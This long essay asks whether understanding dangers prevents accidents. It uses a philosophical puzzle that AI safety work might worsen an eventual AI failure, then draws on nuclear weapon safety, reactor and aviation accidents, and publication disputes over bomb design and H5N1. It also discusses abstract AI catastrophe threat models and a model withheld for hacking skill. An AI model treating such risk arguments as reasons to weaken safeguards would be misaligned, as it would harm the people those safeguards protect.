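Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that research that finishes in time to make AI safer could still make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death.

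Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

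Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists deny the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because safety depends on people who make mistakes and improving it gets harder as it nears perfection, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. Even if safety and danger grew at roughly the same pace, danger would sometimes outpace safety by chance, and each lapse would do more damage as the systems became more powerful.

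The argument depends heavily on the first premise, which is more plausible over long periods. In their replies to critics in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the chance of an alignment failure over thousands of years. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would make a failure about 63 per cent likely within 1,000 years and over 99 per cent likely within 5,000. But the risk may not stay constant. If it began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total chance of a failure would never exceed about 18 per cent. Nobody knows whether researchers could keep halving the risk, but as long as they might, eventual failure isn't certain.

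A small chance of avoiding failure may not be enough, though. If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 10 million, a safety measure that delayed the failure would reduce expected deaths only if it had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of preventing it altogether. If the later failure would kill 100,000, the chance would need to be more than 90 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest when danger rises steeply with capability, provided that no other failure follows the first.

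Other critics accept that failure will come but hope to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues call this response mitigation, and it denies the second premise. Someone could put a net under the climber, and AI developers could limit what a failing system can reach. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but doubt that they would work against a vastly more powerful system. Mitigation could also delay the failure until AI is more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues accept that one measure can both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth having.

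The remaining response, holism, is to consider more than the first failure. People may learn from that failure, or the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate another possibility with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, in that order. If you can save only the village, you should, because the town and the city will be attacked either way. But the first attack will then be on the town and kill more people, so ranking choices by how bad the first disaster is gives the wrong answer.

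Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is less predictable than this. Nobody can be sure that the final catastrophe will come, and an early disaster might make people more careful. Making AI seem safe could also attract money and bring the final catastrophe sooner.

Leaving out safeguards would therefore reduce the overall harm only if an early disaster stopped AI development or made developers much more careful. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet has to stop, but AI companies could repair the fault and carry on, and people would then suffer both the early disaster and the later one. Anthropic's first concrete step after the Hugging Face attack was the 14-day wait that Häggström found almost absurdly inadequate.

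## Whether understanding prevents accidents: nuclear weapons, reactors, boilers and aircraft

The arguments about AI rely heavily on invented numbers because nobody has yet run a superintelligent system. Older dangerous technologies have a record of accidents and near misses. It includes two attempts by American physicists to calculate what a nuclear explosion would do, of which the first was right and the second badly wrong.

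### Two calculations

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere came from the physicist Edward Teller, who raised it with colleagues in 1942. A bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release energy and heat more air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the theorist Hans Bethe thought a runaway reaction very unlikely, while Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer wanted experiments to confirm this. But when the first test took place in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

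Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the following year. The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three compared this loss with the energy fusion could supply. Where they lacked data, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

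The margin was smallest at over 100 billion degrees, where energy losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But a bomb would have had to split all the atoms in more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium to heat enough air to that temperature, and the first bomb split about a kilogram. The report still recommended further work, and in spring 1951 scientists at Y-12, a nuclear plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began building a machine to measure the reaction. They found that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

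The second calculation was for the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the usual explanation that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. The fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons can turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7. Scientists did know little about lithium-7, and one estimate published on the day of the test was about a seventh of the modern value. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes,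 lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and the Livermore laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be known.

For decades weapon scientists repeated a wrong explanation of one of their largest errors, even in Los Alamos's internal documents, so a plausible explanation of a past failure doesn't prove that anyone has found the cause. But people can learn from an accident without understanding it, since this one led to much better measurements of lithium within months.

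The physicists also knew little about nitrogen fusion, but they were right about the atmosphere because the question was easier. They only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, so they could replace each unknown with a pessimistic guess. That would not have worked for predicting Bravo's yield, where an error in either direction would make the answer wrong. An error as large as Bravo's could have eliminated the margin of 1.6, but the guesses behind that margin were already pessimistic, and no bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the margin applied.

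A worst-case argument can still fail if nobody has thought of the worst case. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the American programme went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, until British physicists pointed out that a slow-neutron bomb would fizzle. That oversight only delayed the programme, but a similar one in the argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere could have killed everyone.

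### Bombs that fell by accident

Until the late 1950s, American crews could keep a bomb's nuclear core apart from its ordinary explosives until shortly before use. If the aircraft crashed before then, the explosives might go off, but there could be no nuclear explosion. Designers then began sealing the core inside the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, explain that a surprise attack was feared to leave too little time for assembly. With the core sealed inside, safety depended mainly on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

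On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming steps as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch in the "safe" position, prevented the explosion. Such switches were not very reliable. Donnell (2011) counts 25 in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that operated by accident between 1961 and 1981 because of faulty equipment or human error.

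In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The ordinary explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material. American teams removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later a B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The next day the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

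In March 1968 Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, set the numerical limits now called the Walske criteria. In normal storage and handling, a warhead could have no more than a one in a billion chance of detonating by accident during its lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or fire, the chance could be no more than one in a million. This second limit applied once an accident had happened, so designers could not meet it by assuming that accidents were rare. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) states that any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT counts as a detonation.

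Walske also required warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the ordinary explosives went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation had to be below one in a million. A crash or fire would probably set them off this way, but they have to squeeze the core evenly to cause a nuclear explosion.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Engineers had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break a nuclear weapon's circuits, and that a short circuit would disable the weapon. They had based elaborate probability calculations on these assumptions without testing them. In the late 1960s a new safety group at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, exposed real components to fire and other damage. The group found that circuit boards melted and formed new connections, that wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that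 impacts could force switches closed.

The group based its new approach on three main principles. Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a detonation with a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. The weapon still has to work when someone orders its use, so the barrier contains a "strong link", a rugged mechanical switch that can let the firing energy through. Incompatibility means that the strong link lets this energy through only after receiving a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The signal is often a pattern of 24 steps, and most strong links lock if any step is wrong. Inoperability means that an essential part, the "weak link", breaks permanently before the barrier fails.

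Suppose a bomber crashes and its fuel burns around a bomb. In Donnell's example, the weak link is a capacitor, which stores the electricity for the detonators and fails at about 300°F (150°C). The strong link keeps out stray electricity until about 1,100°F (590°C). The strong link therefore protects the bomb while it could still work, and by the time electricity might get through, the capacitor has failed and the bomb can no longer fire.

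This resembles the argument about the atmosphere. Engineers only need to know which part fails first, not how hot the fire will get or how long it will last. But they do have to make sure both parts heat up together. Plummer and Greenwood write that in the first weapons of this type, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a fire concentrated in one place could have broken a strong link while the capacitor still worked.

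### How engineers support a figure of one in a million

Testing alone could not show that a warhead met Walske's limits. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence that one safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 accidents under one set of conditions. Showing a failure rate of one in a million in the same way would take about 700,000 tests. Donnell points out that such tests often destroy the hardware and that no number of them could cover every possible accident.

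Engineers instead combine two systems that should each fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of both failing in the same accident is at most one in a million. A third system lowers the figure for normal handling to one in a billion. Brewer acknowledges that engineers assert these figures on the basis of physics, limited tests, quality control and expert judgement.

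Most of the uncertainty is about whether the two systems would fail only for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in one accident in 100,000, a single cause such as a shared manufacturing fault defeats both systems. The chance that both fail is then about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, although each system on its own looks as reliable as before. Sandia tries to prevent this by using different materials, mechanisms and design teams for the two systems. A separate Sandia department, with its own funding and managers, looks for weaknesses in the designs.

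None of this requires a nuclear explosion. Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its laboratories have relied on computer models and tests of components. The end of testing has made some safety improvements harder. Plummer and Greenwood report that the laboratories dropped a new type of explosive because they would not certify large changes to the nuclear components without nuclear tests.

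No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each of the 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 had carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of them would cause one. The evidence is weaker still because some of the weapons did not have their cores in place. Most of the accidents also happened before the new safety systems existed, so the lack of explosions shows very little about how well those systems work. The physical argument and component tests are better evidence.

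### Fixes that waited

Sandia's engineers knew about the danger long before the military removed it. In 1974, Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement, according to a history by former Sandia official William Stevens that the National Security Archive (2022) describes. Stevens says officials mostly delayed, and that when Sandia showed them a board of burned and crushed parts, they reacted angrily and took it as a challenge to their management of the weapons.

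They had reasons for caution. Any device that prevents an accidental explosion might also stop a weapon from working in a war, and repairs were expensive. But Weaver reports that by 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new approach, only half of the American stockpile had it. That year, after pressure from Congress and a report in the *Washington Post*, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney stopped bombers on alert from carrying one missile whose safety Sandia had questioned. In 1998, some of the oldest weapons still lacked the new type of strong link.

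In this case, understanding eventually made accidents less likely, but during the delay people depended partly on luck. That understanding did nothing to prevent deliberate use. A strong link opens when it receives the correct signal, so warheads that met Walske's limits would kill just as many people in a war as warheads that didn't.

### Boilers and airliners

People used steam boilers widely before anyone understood why they exploded. James Watt kept his engines at low pressure, but after his patent expired in 1800, others built high-pressure engines that were smaller and more powerful. By an official estimate of 1848, boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed 2,562 people since 1816.

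In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson argues that early safety devices worked less well than their inventors hoped because nobody understood the accidents scientifically. For example, some people thought that boilers exploded because water on hot metal produced an explosive gas. In the 1830s the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers found no support for the gas theory and showed that a gradual build-up of steam could burst a boiler violently.

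They published their results in 1836 and recommended a law. Congress passed a weak one in 1838 and did not require thorough inspections and pressure tests until 1852. Boiler explosions eventually became rare, even though steam pressures rose greatly. Inspectors learned from the research what to look for, but many owners had little reason to act on it until the law required them to.

Aircraft designers learned a similar lesson from the Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, killing 56 people. British investigators put another Comet's body in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside the cabin, as happens during flights. The body split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, from a crack near the corner of a window. Designers then knew they had to protect pressurised cabins much better against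 metal fatigue, which is gradual cracking under repeated stress.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), estimated how often passengers on commercial flights died in accidents or attacks.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
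| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell about 39-fold. Passenger numbers grew about 14-fold between 1970 and 2019, so total deaths also fell. Better understanding of crashes was only one cause. Jet engines became more reliable, and governments enforced stricter rules.

Airlines also had to learn to share what they knew. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The government then set up a system, run by NASA, through which pilots can report mistakes in confidence.

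### What people knew before the reactor disasters

The world's power reactors have together run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving aside smaller accidents, five reactors have melted down or exploded: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The first two were lost in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and the other three in the next 16,000, all after the same tsunami. That suggests an improvement, but with so few disasters it could be partly chance.

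Before each disaster, somebody had found an important part of the problem. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same in 1977, but their reactor was running at low power and came to little harm. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

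Tests in 1983 on a reactor of the Chernobyl type showed that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers told other plants but did not fix the rods. In 2008 the Fukushima plant owner's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which was protected against waves of about 6 metres. Managers asked for more study, and three years later a wave nearly as high as calculated hit the plant.

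These cases suggest that getting existing knowledge to people who would act on it would have helped more than doing more research. They are limited evidence, because ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster, but it is much harder to know how many other warnings turned out to be wrong.

### The argument that some accidents are "normal"

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so failures combine in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also "tightly coupled", which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but leaves people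 time to correct most mistakes.

Accidents are hard to foresee because parts can fail in so many combinations. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers who checked every part and every pair could still miss an accident that required three small failures at once.

Adding safety devices also adds parts that can fail. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises, but in a tightly coupled system they also need to follow central instructions at once. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keeping and improving airliners, whose benefits he thought justified the risk.

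The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear forces. He found many near misses in forces that had seemed carefully managed because they had never caused an accidental nuclear war. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been watching the early-warning radar there, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If the crash had set off a bomb or destroyed the radar, commanders could have mistaken it for the attack the flight was supposed to confirm. Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from near misses because people want to avoid blame, and the officials' reaction to Sandia's burned parts supports his argument.

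Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, had reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations with few serious accidents. On aircraft carriers, they saw crews train constantly and check each other's work, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger. Crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but deferred to whoever had the relevant expertise when things got busy. This at least partly answers the conflict Perrow described between freedom and central control.

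The safety record of airliners also counts against the strongest version of Perrow's theory. Perrow classed flying as complex and tightly coupled, yet the risk to passengers has kept falling. He could reply that he claimed only that the risk could not reach zero. That claim is probably true, but people can't use it to judge whether to expect a disaster every ten years or every ten thousand.

Designers can also make safety depend on fewer parts. The weak link and strong link protect a warhead in a fire even if no one foresaw what would start it. This avoids much of Perrow's problem inside the warhead, but it does not stop someone from believing a false alarm in the larger system of bombers, radars and commanders that worried Sagan.

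### Learning from small failures

Airlines operated nearly 40 million flights in 2019. A fault that causes trouble once in a million flights would therefore appear about 40 times a year, usually without killing anyone, and investigators could compare the cases. The world has about 440 power reactors, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 reactor-years would appear about once every 23 years, by which time many of the people who dealt with the previous case would have retired.

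Reactor operators have partly made up for this by studying smaller problems. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect plants and share reports of failures. In 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. This decline is good evidence that operators learned to prevent common problems, but weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a plant with no unplanned shutdowns can still have a sea wall that is too low.

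Understanding a danger prevents accidents only if the people responsible act on it in time. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a repair, the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

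Engineers can also create small failures on purpose, as Sandia did by burning circuit boards, but they must be sure that the small failure resembles the large one. Before the Comet crashes, the aircraft's makers tested part of a cabin for metal fatigue, and it lasted through more than 15,000 changes of pressure. But they had earlier overloaded the same part to check its strength, which happened to make the metal more resistant to cracking. The aircraft that carried passengers had not been overloaded in this way, and the two that broke up had each made fewer than 1,500 flights.

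## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from new knowledge

When British investigators explained why two Comet airliners had broken up, aircraft designers learned how to build safer cabins, and nobody learned much about how to bring one down. Research on deliberate attacks is different because attackers can use it too. Describing a weakness in a lock informs both locksmiths and burglars, and safety depends on which group can do more with the information.

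### More searching on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. One of its models covers "zero days", software flaws known to an attacker but not to the software's makers or users. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers find A of them while defenders, searching independently, find D. On average, defenders find a share D/N of the flaws that attackers found, which leaves attackers with A × (1 − D/N) that they can still use.

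If the program has 100 flaws and both sides always find the same number, the model gives these results.

| Flaws each side finds | Attackers' flaws that defenders also find | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Better search tools help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate, while a large enough army can defend every point. France had a gap in 1940 because it hadn't extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian border, partly due to the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done better if both it and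 Germany had spent twice as much.

This pattern depends on defenders being able to stop an attack at any point they cover fully. That is roughly true of software, because a repair removes the flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it was unlikely to be true of missile defence, and they left attacks with pathogens for later research. They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders may never reach the lower rows of the table. But two automated tools might find the same flaws more often than two people do, which would help defenders.

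In the model, a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, but in practice somebody still has to repair it. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, attackers in the example can use 37.5 flaws when each side has found 50, and 50 flaws when each side has found all 100. When both sides search equally, better tools eventually reduce the number of usable flaws only if defenders repair more than half of what they find.

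### When publishing helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined when publishing research makes misuse less likely. AI researchers had been arguing about this since February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would get the technology anyway and that defenders needed to study it to prepare.

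Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments are often good ones for software flaws, but only because programmers can usually write a repair within weeks and automatic updates can then deliver it to millions of computers. Researchers have spent decades looking for an HIV vaccine without success, so publishing a way to make a similar virus would help defenders much less than publishing a software flaw would.

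Sometimes a fix exists but is too expensive for most people to adopt. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key for a whole building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing such findings was normal in computer security.

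How much attackers gain from new knowledge depends on what else they need, such as money, equipment or skilled staff, and on whether they would have learned it anyway. Publishing a finding most helps people who can use it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. If five groups could discover a method and 500 could follow a paper describing it, publishing the paper adds 495 potential attackers. A ready-made tool could add thousands more, because its users wouldn't need to understand the paper.

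Researchers often say that someone else would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, because if everyone in a field relied on it, everyone would publish. They want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. This is a reasonable objection to part of Christiano's defence of RLHF, that others would have adopted it anyway. But a shared rule restrains only the people who follow it. If a rival will publish in six months regardless, withholding the result gives defenders six more months, which helps only if they can use the time.

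Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse more often in AI than in computer security, because AI can exploit social habits that a software update can't fix, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The argument is weaker for AI that finds software flaws, since programmers can repair those.

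### A bomb design from public sources

Nuclear engineering is one of Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest examples of knowledge that favours attackers. Plans for a uranium-enriching centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker. Even so, an American experiment in the 1960s suggests that bombs won't spread as fast as knowledge about them does.

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to test whether the next country to seek nuclear weapons, which strategists called the "Nth country", could design a bomb without access to secrets. It hired physicists who had just finished their PhDs and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), three people took part, but one left after a few months and his replacement, R. W. Selden, did most of the work with D. A. Dobson. They used libraries, unclassified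 reports and the laboratory's computing support.

Dobson and Selden thought the simplest bomb would be too easy, so they chose a harder design that used plutonium. They finished in April 1967. Their bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. The government classified the design even though it was based on public sources. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) puts the effort at three person-years and reports that the designers later learned their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

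Two reviewers at Livermore wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with those of Dobson and Selden, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted". The government has kept much of the report secret, so outsiders can't determine who was right. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein found no sign in the report that anyone except the young physicists expected the bomb to work as planned. He nevertheless told Gizmodo that secrecy would not stop a country with three PhD physicists from designing a weapon.

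Designing a nuclear bomb on paper is much easier than building one. Builders also need tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed weapon designers and studied the history of several countries' programmes. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, so much tacit knowledge would be lost that people would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

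Livermore's own history supports them. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two nuclear tests failed. One explosion was so weak it left the test tower standing, as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Livermore's designers were also trying new materials and methods, so inexperience wasn't the only reason for the failures. Dennis writes that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

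Other countries had similar trouble. American officials say China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s and bought advanced equipment from Western companies, but it had no working bomb by 1991. An inspector suggested that a bomb built to one Iraqi design might go off if it fell off a desk. In Iran, centrifuges kept destroying themselves until engineers discovered that sweat from the assemblers' bare hands was unbalancing them. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, thinks Iran probably lost weeks as well as the machines.

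In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie is cautious about how much such cases prove. He notes that nearly every country had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. In Iraq's case, Israel had also bombed a reactor that may have been the intended source of plutonium. Later programmes had one big advantage over the Manhattan Project, since their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less for hydrogen bombs. Of the four other countries that went from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than the United States.

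So a lack of tacit knowledge slows countries down but doesn't stop them, as Dennis also concludes. The larger barrier is making the nuclear material. Dobson and Selden estimated that one plant to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. During the war, up to 45,000 people worked on building the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made American plutonium.

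A weapons programme is also easier for governments to notice because it needs fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enriching uranium requires large buildings or gives off detectable traces, whereas people can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could design them.

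Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could build a crude nuclear bomb. Edward Teller dismissed the idea, and Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis that stressed the many different skills such a group would need. Nobody is known to have tried, so the evidence on tacit knowledge doesn't show that people would be safe if the material became easy to get.

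Carrigan points out that making the material takes knowledge too. She found that successful nuclear states rarely hired foreign weapon scientists and usually sent their own people abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories. She wants governments to track that training as well as uranium. Allison and Herzog add that AI models might supply some of the practical advice, including on enrichment, that people once got only from experienced colleagues. They acknowledge that other scholars are more optimistic, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology. A good adviser might have saved Iran those weeks, but Iran would still have needed the centrifuges, the uranium and a place to hide them.

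The Nth Country Experiment was useful to defenders because it gave the American government good reason not to rely on keeping weapon designs secret, and to put more effort into controlling plutonium and uranium.

### Two disputes about viruses

Controlling materials is much harder in biology, because a laboratory with a small sample of a virus can grow more.

In 2001 Australian scientists published an accidental discovery about mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't make people ill. They had altered the virus, hoping to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile. Instead, the altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. Biologists worried that somebody might try to alter smallpox in a similar way.

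The scientists said they published to warn people. Critics replied that the paper had given makers of biological weapons an idea, though earlier research had hinted at the effect. The warning gave governments a reason to develop drugs against smallpox instead of relying only on vaccines. An attacker would still have needed the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia. That barrier has weakened as biologists have learned to make some viruses from their genetic sequences.

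A bigger dispute began ten years later over H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced forms of it that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people.

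That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. This might have warned defenders without giving attackers the method, but nobody had a system for sharing the details with the health officials and vaccine researchers who wanted them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year.

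Supporters of the research said it proved that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, which some experts had doubted. They also said health officials could watch for the same changes in wild viruses and make vaccines earlier. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, answered that officials were testing too few birds, too slowly, to use such a warning, and that vaccine makers didn't need the results. Proving that a pandemic was possible was a real benefit, but it didn't require publishing the method. Officials did need some of the details to watch for the changes, but they also needed a monitoring system, which barely existed in many of the countries where the virus was common.

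Critics also objected to the experiments themselves, because a virus could escape by accident even if nobody published the results. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier argued that accident rates from other laboratories didn't apply to his, which took extra precautions, and calculated that a virus would escape and spread less than once in 33 billion years.

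An estimate that low depends on the calculation being correct. Even a one in 1,000 chance that it leaves out an important way for the virus to escape would matter far more than the calculated figure. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also an estimate, based on a few past accidents in laboratories that worked under different conditions.

American policy has changed several times since then. In October 2014 the government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research on flu and two other viruses. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The government allowed the work again in December 2017, with a special review of each proposal, and in May 2024 it announced broader rules that were to start a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. His order gave officials 120 days to write the new rules and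 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the rules were ready. The officials missed the deadline.

Rules about funding don't apply to laboratories that pay for their own work, and the order called for a separate plan to cover those. The suspension reduces the risk of an accident in the meantime. It may also stop useful research, depending on how broadly officials interpret "dangerous", which the new rules were supposed to settle.

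### Project Glasswing

Software should be the best case for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic had decided that the model was too good at hacking for general release. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the aim was to let defenders search for flaws with the new tool before attackers had one as good.

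By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. An update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that finding flaws used to limit progress, but that the limit is now how quickly people can check, report and repair them. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

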